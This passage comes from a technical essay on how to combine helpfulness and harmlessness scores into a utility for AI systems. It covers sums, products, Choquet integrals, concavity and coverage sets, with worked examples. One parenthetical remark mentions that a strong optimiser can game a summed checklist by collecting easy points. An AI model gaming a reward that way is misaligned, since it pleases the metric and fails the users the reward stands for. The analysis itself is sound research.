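The formula divides 9! by the product of these lengths, 8,640, and gives 42. With four levels per objective, it gives 16!/(7 × 6² × 5³ × 4⁴ × 3³ × 2²) = 24,024, which matches OEIS's *A039622 Number of n X n Young tableaux*.

The rankings that weighted sums can produce are also easy to count if the levels are equally spaced. If utility is w × helpfulness + harmlessness, the ranking changes only when w passes a value at which two combinations tie. If one combination is p levels higher on helpfulness and the other is q levels higher on harmlessness, they tie at w = q/p. With three levels, p and q can each be 1 or 2, so ties occur at 1/2, 1 and 2. These values divide the possible weights into four intervals, each with its own ranking. With four levels, ties occur at 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1, 3/2, 2 and 3, so there are eight rankings. Even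 with whole-number scores from 0 to 10, weighted sums give only 64 rankings.

Counting additive rankings is harder, and nobody has a formula for it. Mallows and Vanderbei (2015), in *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?*, used a computer to test each monotone ranking. Their program searched for values v₁ and v₂ that put the sums in the right order and made the smallest gap between neighbouring sums as large as possible. The ranking is additive exactly when that gap can be positive. They found 36 additive rankings with three levels and 6,660 with four. Both counts also appear in Mallows (2013), *A211400 Rectangular array, read by upward diagonals*, an integer sequence whose original version, calculated by hand, had 24 instead of 36.

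| Levels on the two objectives | Strictly monotone | Additive | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| 3 and 3 | 42 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 462 | 295 | 6 |
| 4 and 4 | 24,024 | 6,660 | 8 |

The first row is an instance of a general result. Mallows and Vanderbei prove that if one of two objectives has only two levels, every strictly monotone ranking is additive. The two-level objective adds a fixed bonus to the utility, and the modeller can space the levels of the other objective to match the ranking. So if a developer labels answers only as "safe" or "unsafe" and grades them for helpfulness, any strictly monotone ranking will fit a sum.

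When both objectives have at least three levels, additive rankings become rare as more levels are added. They make up 86% of monotone rankings on the 3 × 3 grid and 28% on the 4 × 4 grid. *Realizable Standard Young Tableaux* (Araujo, Black and colleagues, 2023) proves that the share tends to zero. With n levels on each objective, there are roughly n⁴ⁿ additive rankings, whereas the exponent in the number of all monotone rankings grows with n².

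These figures are shares of possible rankings, not of people, and they show how much a modeller assumes by choosing each form. They don't show that 72% of users would be misrepresented on a 4 × 4 grid, because most monotone rankings of a fine grid are irregular, and I doubt anybody has preferences like that. The step from additive to weighted sums is also very large, and comes entirely from assuming that equal differences in level on an objective add equal utility. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example, someone prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. A weighted sum can't represent both preferences, since the first makes trousers worth more than jackets, but a sum with diminishing returns can.

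### A monotone ranking that no sum produces

One of the six rankings that monotonicity allows and additivity excludes is, from worst to best:

00, 10, 01, 02, 20, 11, 21, 12, 22.

A user with this ranking looks at the lower of the two levels first. The five answers with a zero on either objective come at the bottom, and 22 comes at the top. To see that no sum fits, let h₀, h₁ and h₂ be the values of the three helpfulness levels and s₀, s₁ and s₂ those of the harmlessness levels. Three of her preferences would require:

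- 01 over 10: h₀ + s₁ > h₁ + s₀
- 20 over 02: h₂ + s₀ > h₀ + s₂
- 12 over 21: h₁ + s₂ > h₂ + s₁

Adding the three lines gives h₀ + h₁ + h₂ + s₀ + s₁ + s₂ on both sides, so this number would have to be greater than itself. The first two preferences together imply that going from level 1 to level 2 is worth more on helpfulness than on harmlessness, and the third implies the opposite.

The same three preferences account for all six rankings that no sum can represent. Together with monotonicity, they force the order 10, 01, 02, 20, 21, 12, but 11 can go anywhere between 01 and 21, which gives three rankings. Reversing all three preferences gives three more. Mallows and Vanderbei found sums for all the others, so sums can represent 42 − 6 = 36 rankings.

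A sum can put the lower level first, but it can't represent this particular combination of tie-breaks. If the user had preferred 02 to 20 and kept everything else the same, a sum would work, with helpfulness levels worth 0, 6 and 8 and harmlessness levels worth 0, 7 and 10.

Her ranking also satisfies preferential independence and, trivially, the Thomsen condition, because she is never indifferent. This is consistent with Debreu's theorem, which requires scores without gaps. If the modeller extended her ranking continuously to all the scores in between, the Thomsen condition would fail somewhere.

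Proofs of this kind are called cancellation arguments. The modeller looks for a list of preferences in which each level of each objective appears equally often on the preferred side and on the other side. Bouyssou and Pirlot state that a complete ranking of a finite set has an additive representation exactly when no such list contradicts it. The lists may need to be long, and no maximum length is enough for grids of every size. In practice, instead of checking lists by hand, modellers turn each preference into an inequality and use linear programming to look for a solution, as Mallows and Vanderbei did.

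### Thresholds and priorities

Some people fall outside the additive family for simpler reasons, because one objective sometimes makes no difference to them at all.

Treating utility as a sum, v₁(helpfulness) + v₂(harmlessness), rules out a user who accepts an answer if both scores are at least 5 and otherwise considers it useless. Her utility is 1 or 0. When harmlessness is 4, raising helpfulness from 4 to 6 gains her nothing, so v₁(6) would have to equal v₁(4). When harmlessness is 6, the same rise makes the answer acceptable, so v₁(6) would have to be greater than v₁(4). Whether she prefers the more helpful answer depends on harmlessness, which violates preferential independence even with two objectives.

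It may not matter much. Give each objective one point if it passes, and add the points. Acceptable answers get 2 and all others get 0 or 1, so the sum still picks an acceptable answer whenever there is one. It goes wrong when there isn't, or when the user faces a gamble. She would take a 10% chance of an acceptable answer over the certainty of an answer that passes on one objective only, whereas the average number of points could favour the certain one. (A strong optimiser can also game a summed checklist by collecting the easy points.)

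The user with the threshold utility from the earlier examples, "s if s < 4, otherwise 10 + h", cares about helpfulness only when harmlessness is at least 4. No sum can represent her preferences, because helpfulness has no effect below the threshold and a positive effect above it. But if she also used helpfulness to break ties between unsafe answers, and scores were whole numbers from 0 to 10, the sum h + 11 × min(s, 4) would rank every answer correctly. An unsafe answer would get at most 10 + 33 = 43, and a safe one at least 44. So a sum can give one objective strict priority up to a threshold, but it can't make the other objective matter only above it.

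Zhang and colleagues' reward in STAIR is further from a sum than either of these. Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one, so when two answers have the same safety score, that score can reverse the preference for the more helpful one, not just remove it.

### Sums when there is risk

Complements are easier to miss when all choices are certain. The product h × s, which looks like a clear case of complements, ranks sure answers with positive scores the same way as the sum log h + log s. The difference appears with gambles. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a user might choose between a coin flip that gives an answer either best on both objectives or worst on both, and a flip that gives an answer best on one objective and worst on the other. Each flip gives her the same chance of a good score on each objective, so she is indifferent if her utility is a sum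 and she goes by average utility. If her utility is the product, it averages 0.5 for the first flip and 0 for the second.

Ralph Keeney developed a weaker condition for this setting in the early 1970s. In Keeney (1971), *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, he introduced utility independence, which requires that a person's preferences between gambles on one objective don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. For example, if she is indifferent between a helpfulness of 6 and a coin flip between 2 and 9 when harmlessness is 3, she must also be indifferent when it is 8. If this holds for every group of objectives, her utility has the form

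1 + k·u(x) = (1 + k·k₁·u₁(x₁)) × (1 + k·k₂·u₂(x₂)) × …,

or it is additive, which is the case k = 0. Here u and each uᵢ run from 0 to 1, kᵢ is the utility of an option that is best on objective i and worst on all the others, and k follows from the kᵢ. With two objectives the formula reduces to

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)·u₁u₂.

If k₁ = k₂ = 0.3, the objectives are complements, and the two coin flips are worth 0.5 and 0.3. If k₁ = k₂ = 0.7, they are substitutes, and the flips are worth 0.5 and 0.7. As k₁ and k₂ shrink towards zero, the utility approaches the plain product, which OpenAI used as the reward for safe completions.

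The multiplicative form is attractive because it needs only one more number than a sum and people can check its assumptions. Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) reduces these to one assumption per objective, each about either a trade-off between two objectives or gambles on a single one, and applies the result to a six-objective decision about Mexico City's airport. His *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971) also discusses using forms based on utility independence as approximations when the assumptions don't hold.

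The multiplicative form depends on bounded scores. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) shows that if utility has no upper or lower bound, either the additive form holds or some preferences reverse. With k₁ = k₂ = 0.3, the slope of u in u₁ is 0.3 + 0.4u₂. This is positive while u₂ stays between 0 and 1, but if u₂ fell below −0.75, raising u₁ would lower u. A modeller who multiplies raw reward-model scores, which often have no fixed range, should probably check for this.

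### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral is more general than a weighted sum but less general than an arbitrary monotone function. It assigns a weight to each group of objectives as well as to each single objective. The weight of the empty group is 0, the weight of the full group is 1, and adding an objective to a group never lowers its weight.

Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a weight of 0.2 alone and a weight of 1 together. Answer A from the earlier example scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. Both scores reach 2, so the first 2 points count at the full weight of 1. Only helpfulness goes above 2, so its remaining 7 points count at 0.2. The total is 2 + 1.4 = 3.4. By the same method, B at (5, 5) gets 5, C at (2, 9) gets 3.4 and D at (4, 4) gets 4. B has the highest total, which is impossible under a weighted sum.

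With two objectives this integral is the same as

0.2h + 0.2s + 0.6 × min(h, s).

If the individual weights add up to more than 1, the objectives are substitutes, and a max replaces the min. With weights of 0.8 each, the utility is 0.2h + 0.2s + 0.6 × max(h, s), and A and C tie for the highest utility, at 7.6. With either the min or the max, utility never falls when a score rises. With individual weights of 0.5 each, the interaction disappears and the integral is an ordinary weighted sum.

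A Choquet integral can also produce the ranking that no sum can produce. Let the helpfulness levels have values h of 0, 2 and 7, and the harmlessness levels have values s of 0, 1 and 2. If utility is 0.1h + 0.3s + 0.6 × min(h, s), the nine combinations, in the order 00, 10, 01, 02, 20, 11, 21, 12, 22, have utilities of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.5.

The general version needs a weight for almost every group of objectives, so ten objectives require 1,022 numbers. Modellers therefore often allow interactions only between pairs, which reduces this to 54. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) uses the pairwise version in an image classifier to combine scores for concepts such as "muzzle" and "tail". On all four datasets, the classifier's accuracy was first or second among the methods compared. This shows that a computer can learn such functions from data, but it isn't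 evidence about whether people's utilities have this form.

The main objection to the Choquet integral is that min(h, s) compares a helpfulness score with a harmlessness score, so a 5 has to mean the same on both scales. Bouyssou and Pirlot consider this assumption far from natural when the objectives are of different kinds. If the developer regrades harmlessness so that every old 5 becomes a 7, adjusting the harmlessness term can keep a sum the same, but the minimum may switch from one score to the other. Kazmierczak and colleagues rescale each concept's scores to run from 0 to 1 on their training images and treat the results as comparable. For a utility function, someone would have to ask the user how the two scales compare.

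### The case for sums

Specifying a utility as a sum takes much less information than the alternatives. With five objectives and whole-number scores from 0 to 10, there are 161,051 possible outcome vectors. An additive utility needs at most ten numbers per objective, or 50 in total, and a weighted sum needs five. Each stated preference is a linear inequality in those numbers, so standard software can fit their values quickly. If the software finds that no solution exists, the modeller can either ask the person to reconsider an answer or look for a missing interaction.

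A sum is also easy to explain. The developer can tell a user how many points her answer gained or lost on each objective, and she can disagree with one term without reconsidering the others. Bouyssou and Pirlot count simplicity as an advantage because people have a limited ability to handle complicated models. But they warn against reading the weights of a weighted sum as the "importance" of the objectives. If the developer rescales harmlessness from 0–10 to 0–100, its weight has to fall to a tenth, even though the user cares about harmlessness as much as before.

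Even when a person's utility isn't a sum, a sum may work well for choosing between similar answers, though badly for choosing between very different ones. Near any point where utility is smooth, a weighted sum of small changes in the scores gives nearly the right change in utility. For instance, the product h × s is close to 5h + 5s − 25 around (5, 5). At (6, 6), the product is 36 and the approximation gives 35. At (9, 2), the product is 18 but the approximation gives 30, which would put A above B.

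A weighted sum cannot approximate the utility of the user who judges by the lower score, even locally, when the two scores are equal. At (5, 5), a small gain in either helpfulness or harmlessness alone adds nothing to her utility, but a small gain in both does. Regressions on human ratings can help to estimate how many people judge as she does.

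## Can we assume diminishing returns or a preference for balance?

Treating utility as a sum does not determine the shape of each term's curve. Modellers usually choose curves that flatten as the score rises, arguing either that each extra unit of an objective is worth less than the one before or that people like a mixture of two extremes at least as much as the less attractive extreme. Neither claim implies the other, though they are easily confused.

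### Two separate claims

Diminishing returns are simplest for a single term of a sum. In *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018) express them as the condition that a small extra amount ε adds at least as much when the person has less:

v(a + ε) − v(a) ≥ v(b + ε) − v(b) whenever a ≤ b.

A utility function is concave only if returns don't increase in any direction, including when several scores rise together, so checking each objective separately isn't enough. For example, the product of helpfulness and harmlessness, h × s, isn't concave. With harmlessness fixed, each point of helpfulness adds the same amount, but when both scores rise together from 1 to 2 to 3, utility rises from 1 to 4 to 9.

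The four users below cover every combination of returns on a single objective and attitude to balance. Each compares either answer A, which scores (9, 2), or its mirror image C, which scores (2, 9), with their midpoint, (5.5, 5.5). In the third row, p is h/10 and q is s/10.

| Utility | Each extra point of helpfulness is worth | A or C | Midpoint | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √h + √s | less | 4.41 | 4.69 | balance |
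| (h × s)² | more | 324 | 915 | balance |
| √(p + q − pq) | less | 0.96 | 0.89 | extremes |
| h² + s² | more | 85 | 60.5 | extremes |

The user in the third row has diminishing returns on both objectives but dislikes balance because the objectives are substitutes for her. The user in the second row has increasing returns but likes balance because the objectives are complements.

If utility is a sum of terms, one for each objective, then diminishing returns and a preference for balance are nearly equivalent. When every term has diminishing returns, the sum is concave and therefore quasi-concave. Conversely, the Debreu–Koopmans theorem shows that a quasi-concave sum can have at most one non-concave term. Confusing the two claims therefore does harm mostly when objectives interact.

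A modeller can often make a quasi-concave utility concave by rescaling it, for example by replacing h × s with √(h × s). But some quasi-concave utilities can't be made concave by any rescaling. The mathematician Werner Fenchel gave the example s + √(h + s²), whose indifference curves (the lines along which utility stays the same) are straight but not parallel.

### Needs, losses and risks

The oldest argument for diminishing returns is that needs become less urgent as people meet them. Someone with one bucket of water drinks it, someone with three also washes, and someone with ten also waters the garden. As long as people can put each new bucket to the most urgent remaining use, it can't be worth more than the one before. The argument fails when a use needs a minimum amount. For example, half a course of antibiotics may be worth nothing, in which case the second half is worth more than the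 first.

Loss aversion supports concavity only at a person's current position. People often mind losing £100 more than they enjoy gaining £100, so their utility is steeper just below that position than just above it, as concavity requires. But in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, utility is convex for losses, so a second lost £100 hurts less than the first.

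Risk aversion is closer to what modellers need. If a person chooses by average utility, always preferring a gamble's average outcome for certain to the gamble itself is the same as having a concave utility function. However, this concerns gambles and tells us little about balance between objectives. The user with utility (h × s)² prefers the midpoint to A or C, but she would take a coin flip between (1, 1) and (9, 9), with an average utility of 3,281, over a certain (5, 5), with a utility of 625.

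"Mixture" can also mean two things here. Mixing A and C may mean giving an answer with their average scores or tossing a coin to decide which one the user gets. In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) tested for a taste for coin-toss mixtures in a recent set of choices between money lotteries. Assuming this taste ruled out nothing further when people only had to prefer better chances of more money, but it did rule something out when they also had to dislike risk. Quah and Tang suggest that a taste for mixtures, which is one sense of caution, may not go together with risk aversion in practice.

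Another reason economists assume a taste for mixtures is that it helps them prove that markets and games have equilibria. But being useful in proofs doesn't make the assumption any more likely to be true.

### Soft maximin

In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, presented at a 2021 workshop, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas turned these ideas into utility functions for AI agents. They wanted a compromise between a plain sum and maximin, which counts only the lowest score, like the user with min(h, s). They thought that a sum was too simple a model of human values, that a fully flexible model might need impractical amounts of data, and that assuming a shape was a reasonable middle ground.

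Their most successful function has the name "split-function exp-log loss aversion", or SFELLA. It scales each objective's value xᵢ by a constant cᵢ, transforms it and adds the results:

U = Σᵢ f(cᵢxᵢ), where f(z) = ln(z + 1) if z > 0, and f(z) = 1 − e^(−z) otherwise.

This utility is additive and concave, with gains counted logarithmically and losses exponentially. The two pieces have the same slope at zero, so small gains and small losses count almost equally, but the asymmetry grows quickly as they get larger. With all cᵢ equal to 1, offsetting a loss of 1 on one objective requires a gain of 4.6 on another, offsetting a loss of 2 requires a gain of 594, and offsetting a loss of 3 requires a gain of about 190 million.

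Smith and colleagues tested the function in four small grid worlds from earlier research on avoiding side effects. In each, the agent received one reward for completing a task and another for leaving its surroundings alone:

- In two of the worlds, it carried bottles along a corridor and might drop some on the way. Dropped bottles broke in one world and stayed intact in the other.
- In another, it had to move a box out of its path without pushing it irreversibly into a corner.
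- In the last, it could take a short cut through doors, and ideally would close them behind it.

The researchers judged the agents by a hidden score that also penalised lasting damage, for example by deducting 50 points for each bottle left on the ground. The competing method used a threshold, first raising the side-effects objective to a minimum and only then pursuing the task.

Smith and colleagues found that SFELLA learned faster. In later, longer experiments, the thresholded agent was already optimal by the end of training at the original reward scales, so SFELLA could do better only during training. The difference was clearest with breakable bottles. In some runs, the thresholded agent's progress on the task stalled around episode 2,000 and recovered only around episode 4,000, probably because an agent that pursues only safety until it is safe enough learns little about the task in the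 meantime. When the researchers rounded SFELLA's inputs into coarser and coarser steps, its lead shrank and then vanished. This supports that explanation and suggests that much of the benefit came from having no flat stretches rather than from concavity itself.

SFELLA did worse than the thresholded method in the box-pushing world. The researchers had also expected SFELLA to cope better when they multiplied a reward by factors from 0.01 to 100. When they rescaled the side-effects reward, SFELLA did better than the thresholded method in 5 of 16 cases and worse in 2.

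They also compared SFELLA with an older function that uses the exponential curve for both gains and losses, which limits how much utility any gain can add. The agent had to keep up its supplies of food and drink and could also collect gold. When gold was 16 times as plentiful as it was initially, the SFELLA agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, while the agent with the older function spent 40. As gold became more plentiful, the agent with the older function eventually went to collect it less often. So two functions with diminishing returns can lead to quite different behaviour.

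We can't learn much about human values from grid worlds with two or three objectives, and agents have changed a lot since then. But researchers still aim to stop a high score on one objective from making up for a disaster on another. OpenAI does this by multiplying helpfulness and safety scores.

### Why purchases can't refute concavity

Economists have plenty of data on what people buy at known prices, and it would be natural to use them to check whether utility is concave. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that this is impossible. An appendix to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) restates his theorem. For any finite set of purchases from ordinary budgets, the following are equivalent:

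- Some locally non-satiated utility function fits the purchases. Locally non-satiated means that, however good a bundle of goods is, a slightly different one would be better.
- The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, the one she bought is at least as good, and if she would have had money left over, it is better. The axiom forbids any chain of these comparisons that leads from a bundle back to itself and includes a "better".
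- Some strictly increasing, continuous and concave utility function fits the purchases.

The step from the axiom to the concave function is the surprising one. Let xₖ be the bundle that the shopper bought at prices pₖ. If the purchases satisfy the axiom, we can find a utility φₖ and a positive number λₖ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases j and k,

φⱼ ≤ φₖ + λₖ pₖ·(xⱼ − xₖ),

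where pₖ·(xⱼ − xₖ) is the extra cost of bundle j at the prices of purchase k. Now define the utility of any bundle x as

U(x) = the minimum over k of [φₖ + λₖ pₖ·(x − xₖ)].

Each expression in brackets is a weighted sum plus a constant, and the minimum of such functions is concave. The inequalities ensure that U(xₖ) = φₖ. Any bundle the shopper could have afforded when she bought xₖ cost no more than xₖ, so its utility is at most φₖ. Therefore, according to U, she always bought the best bundle available.

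Suppose a shopper's true utility is x² + y², where x and y are the quantities she buys of two goods. She always spends her whole budget on whichever good is cheaper. With £10 and prices of £1 and £2, for example, she buys ten units of the £1 good. Someone with the utility x + y would do the same, so a plain sum fits every purchase she makes, even though she has increasing returns and dislikes balance.

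*New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) explains that the hypothesis that a consumer maximises a concave utility has the same empirical content as the apparently much weaker hypothesis of local non-satiation. Decades of data that fit concave utilities are therefore not evidence that people have them. In machine learning, Zadimoghaddam and Roth conclude that learning a monotone, concave utility from purchases is as hard as learning any utility at all, so they assume more, for instance that utility is linear.

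### Why the budgets must be straight

A shopper who likes extremes has indifference curves with dents in them. A straight budget line can never touch the inside of a dent, because it reaches the two sides first, so we can fill in the dents with straight segments without changing any prediction about what she buys. Harold Hotelling noticed this before Afriat, and pointed out that a sudden jump in purchases as prices change may reveal a dent but can't show how deep it is.

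Purchases from a curved budget can show that a shopper's utility isn't quasi-concave. Suppose each good gets more expensive as she buys more of it, so that the bundle (x, y) costs x² + y², and she has 100 to spend. She buys (10, 0) once and (0, 10) another time. Both must be the best she can afford, so she likes them equally. If her utility is quasi-concave, she likes their midpoint, (5, 5), at least as much as either. But she could also have afforded (7, 7), which costs 98 and has more of both goods than (5, 5). If she always prefers more, she would have bought (7, 7) instead, so her utility can't be quasi-concave. With a straight budget, x + y ≤ 10, she couldn't have afforded any bundle with more of both goods than (5, 5), so the same purchases wouldn't have ruled out quasi-concavity.

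Quah and Tang show that if the bundles a consumer can't afford always form a convex set, her purchases can never distinguish quasi-concave preferences from other strictly monotone ones, even with infinitely many observations. Straight budgets and budgets with quantity discounts meet this condition, but budgets where prices rise with the quantity bought do not. Similarly, *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) reports that choices from curved budgets can fit a utility made up of an amount of money plus a term for goods without fitting any concave utility of that form.

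Richer data can also refute the assumption that people prefer balance. If the shopper listed every bundle she would be equally happy to buy at equal prices, she would name (10, 0) and (0, 10) but not (5, 5), which would show that she dislikes balance. But purchase records normally contain only the bundle she bought.

### Testing the taste for balance with given options

A user who chooses between an AI system's draft answers has no budget line, so her choices can refute quasi-concavity. But some choices that look like a taste for extremes are consistent with it. For example, a user may rank answer B, at (5, 5), below both A and C. An equal-weight sum, which is quasi-concave, gives the same ranking, since B is worse on both objectives than the midpoint of A and C.

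Suppose the developer adds an answer E with scores of (6, 6), and the user ranks it below both A and C. Her utility then can't be both monotone and quasi-concave. If it were, E would be at least as good as the worse of A and C, because it dominates their midpoint.

Quah and Tang turn this reasoning into a general test, which works as follows for monotone preferences:

1. List every option that the user has strictly preferred to something.
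2. For each option on the list, check whether she preferred it to anything that equals or dominates a mixture of the listed options. If she didn't, cross it off.
3. Repeat with the shorter list.

If the list ends up empty, some monotone, quasi-concave utility fits all her choices. If a round removes nothing while options remain, no such utility fits them. The test takes at most as many rounds as there are options on the first list. If she has preferred A and C to E, neither comes off the list, but if she has preferred them only to B, both come off in the first round, because no mixture of A and C scores 5 or lower on both objectives.

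The test needs strict preferences. If a click on A might only mean that A is no worse than E, the user could be indifferent between all the answers, and indifference is consistent with any taste for balance.

### What survives a change of scale

The test also takes the scores at face value, which matters more than it may seem. Modellers can change a scale in several ways. They can transform the utility with an increasing function, which leaves every ranking of sure options the same. They can regrade one objective, keeping its answers in the same order but changing the gaps between their scores. Or they can change only an objective's unit or zero, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

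| Shape | After transforming utility | After regrading one objective | After changing one objective's unit or zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | kept | kept | kept |
| Additive | may be lost | kept | kept |
| Quasi-concave | kept | may be lost | kept |
| Concave | may be lost | may be lost | kept |
| Linear | may be lost | may be lost | kept, with a new weight and perhaps a constant |

Monotonicity is the only shape that survives all three. A preference for balance can disappear when scores are rescaled. Suppose a user's utility is x + y, and we replace each score with its square root, so that a = √x and b = √y. Her utility is now a² + b². On the old scale, (9, 1), (1, 9) and their midpoint (5, 5) all have a utility of 10. On the new scale, the first two become (3, 1) and (1, 3), and their midpoint (2, 2) has a utility of 8. Her preferences among answers are the same, but the new midpoint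 is a different answer, which would have scored (4, 4) on the old scale.

Suppose a person's utility is a sum of strictly monotone terms, v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + …, with one term for each objective. If the modeller measures each objective by the value of its term, the person's utility becomes a plain sum with equal weights. We can therefore say whether helpfulness has diminishing returns for that person only after fixing a scale for measuring it.

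Some attitudes to balance don't depend on the scale. A user who judges by the lower score has a quasi-concave utility however the modeller regrades the objectives, and one who judges by the higher score never does. Richter and Rubinstein (2019), in *Convex preferences*, define a preference for balance using only orderings. A person has several criteria, each of which ranks the options. Suppose that, for every criterion, the person likes some option at least as much as option a, even though it ranks no higher than option b on that criterion. Then the person must like b at least as much as a.

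When the criteria are helpfulness and harmlessness, this rules out the user who likes A and C equally and B less. C is less helpful than B, and A is less harmless than B, so B should be at least as good as both. Her choices are compatible with a taste for balance on the current scale, but not on every scale. Richter and Rubinstein show that, under general conditions, strict preferences of this kind amount to judging each option by its lowest score, after suitably rescaling the scores. A taste for balance that doesn't depend on the scale is therefore a much stronger assumption than ordinary quasi-concavity.

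### Scores without a natural unit

Kilograms and days in hospital have a meaning outside the model, so a claim about the value of the tenth kilogram is at least a claim about something. A reward model's scores usually have no such unit. Developers typically train a reward model on pairs of answers, so that a larger gap in scores corresponds to a higher chance that raters pick the better answer. The gap reflects how reliably raters agree, which is different from how much they care. Almost everybody would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, although the improvement is tiny. (Scores from rubrics can have uneven gaps as well.)

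Suppose a reward model gives scores between 0 and 1. One answer gets 0.99 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, and another gets 0.8 for both. If the developer adds the scores with equal weights, the balanced answer wins by 1.6 to 1.49. If the developer first applies the logit to each score, as Meta did to its combined reward for Llama 2, the gap between 0.8 and 0.99 grows, and the lopsided answer wins by 4.6 to 2.8 with the same equal weights.

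Even a change of unit, which keeps utility concave, can greatly change the trade-offs. In SFELLA, offsetting a loss of 2 in one objective takes a gain of 594 in the other. If the developer measures both objectives in units twice as large and leaves the constants cᵢ at 1, the same loss becomes 1, and offsetting it takes a gain of only about 9 of the original units. The later experiments left the constants at 1, although the researchers noted that the function suits inputs between roughly −3 and 3.

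A developer who assumes diminishing returns in raw reward-model scores is assuming something about the scoring scale as much as about users. It would be safer to ask people to compare answers at several points on the scale before choosing a utility curve.

### Who is left out

Someone with an aspiration level may have an S-shaped utility function, with increasing returns until she reaches that level and diminishing returns after it. An assumption of concavity would rule out such preferences. In *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions*, Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018) optimize for the worst case over a family of utility functions. They assume only quasi-concavity, partly to include aspirations of this kind.

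Assuming quasi-concavity works if there is one objective, because every monotone function of a single score is quasi-concave. It often fails when a person has aspirations on two objectives and her utility is the sum of a term for each. Suppose each term is 3(x/10)² − 2(x/10)³, where x is her score on that objective. This is steepest at a score of 5. When she is badly off, she prefers extremes, because (4, 0) and (0, 4) are each worth 0.35 and their midpoint (2, 2) is worth 0.21. When she is well off, she prefers balance, because (10, 6) and (6, 10) are each worth 1.65 and their midpoint (8, 8) is worth 1.79. A student with too little time to pass two exams may sensibly behave like this, concentrating on one until she is sure of passing it.

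Assuming quasi-concavity also rules out users who would rather have one excellent score than two middling ones. For example, a user might prefer either a full answer or a clear refusal to a hedged half-answer. If the developer assumes that she likes balance, the system will give her the half-answer.

A utility function that jumps at a threshold partway up the scale is not concave, but it may still be quasi-concave, depending on the rule. If a user accepts an answer only when both scores are at least 5, her utility is quasi-concave, because any mixture of two acceptable answers is also acceptable. If she instead counts how many scores reach 5, her utility is not quasi-concave, because (5, 0) and (0, 5) each get one point while their midpoint, (2.5, 2.5), gets none.

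But some people with a threshold have concave utility functions. For example, h + 11 × min(s, 4) puts harmlessness first up to a score of 4 when scores are whole numbers, and it is concave because both of its terms are.

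## Which policies must be kept under each assumption, and does a best one exist?

A developer who doesn't know a user's utility function can store several policies and let her choose one later. A policy is a rule, possibly random, by which an AI system chooses its actions or answers. How many policies to store depends on the family of utility functions the developer assumes, whether policies may be random, and whether the user cares about average results or each result separately.

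### Coverage sets

A coverage set for a family of utility functions contains at least one best policy for every function in the family. It can be smaller than the undominated set, because the developer needs only one of two policies that tie.

If every user's utility function is a weighted sum, it is enough to keep a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every choice of weights. In the running example, this set consists of A at (9, 2) and C at (2, 9), because B at (5, 5) is unsupported and D is dominated. Convex coverage sets are fairly easy to find, because fixed weights turn the list of scores into a single reward, which any ordinary reinforcement learning method can maximise. The developer repeats this with different weights until no new policies turn up.

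If users may have any strictly monotone utility, the developer also needs B, which completes the Pareto front. Leaving it out would fail a user with the utility min(h − 5, s − 5) + 0.01(h + s), who values B at 0.1 and every other answer at less than zero. For any member of a finite front, replacing the two 5s with that member's scores and making the last term small enough gives a strictly monotone user for whom only that member is best.

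Finding the front takes a lot of computation when there are many objectives. *Divide and Conquer* describes an algorithm that searches for it in rounds, solving one single-objective problem per round. With d objectives, the algorithm needs at most 10ᵈ − 9ᵈ rounds to locate the front to within a tenth of each score's range. This limit is 19 rounds for two objectives, 271 for three and 40,951 for five.

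### What random policies add

Suppose the system tosses a fair coin before each answer and gives A on heads and C on tails. Its average scores are (5.5, 5.5), which dominate B's. More generally, if it gives C with probability q and A otherwise, its average scores are (9 − 7q, 2 + 7q), which dominate B's when q is between 3/7 and 4/7. A user who cares only about averages therefore never needs B.

This holds generally because mixing two policies gives an average on the straight line between their averages. Once random policies are available, the set of achievable averages is therefore convex, and every point on its Pareto front is best for some weighted sum. Each such point is either in the convex coverage set or a mixture of policies that tie under the same weights. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* notes that a convex coverage set of non-random policies is therefore enough to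 build a coverage set for monotone users. With two objectives, no user needs a mixture of more than two policies.

A developer who assumes linear utility when it is really only monotone then still stores every policy needed. But the assumption matters for choosing the mixture. The user who judges by the lower score wants A and C used equally often. The user with the threshold utility "s if s < 4, otherwise 10 + h" wants C used only 2/7 of the time, which gives average scores of (7, 4) and just meets her threshold.

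In her case, the policy meets the harmlessness threshold only on average, and five answers in seven have a harmlessness of 2. *Divide and Conquer* notes that people often prefer non-random policies for safety, accountability or interpretability, and the front of non-random policies can have dents.

### An experiment with sunken treasure

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compared three learning methods on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in which an agent steers a submarine towards one of ten treasures. The more valuable treasures are further away, and each step subtracts one point from a second objective. All ten treasures are on the Pareto front, which curves inwards.

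All three methods were forms of Q-learning, in which an agent learns to predict the rewards that follow each action:

- The linear version maximised a weighted sum of the predictions.
- The Chebyshev version minimised the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, which can in principle pick out unsupported policies.
- Pareto Q-learning stored a whole set of undominated predictions and so learned many policies at once.

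The linear and Chebyshev versions each ran with 11 different pairs of weights, and Shah and Jeewa averaged the results over ten trials.

| | Linear | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | True front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies found | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
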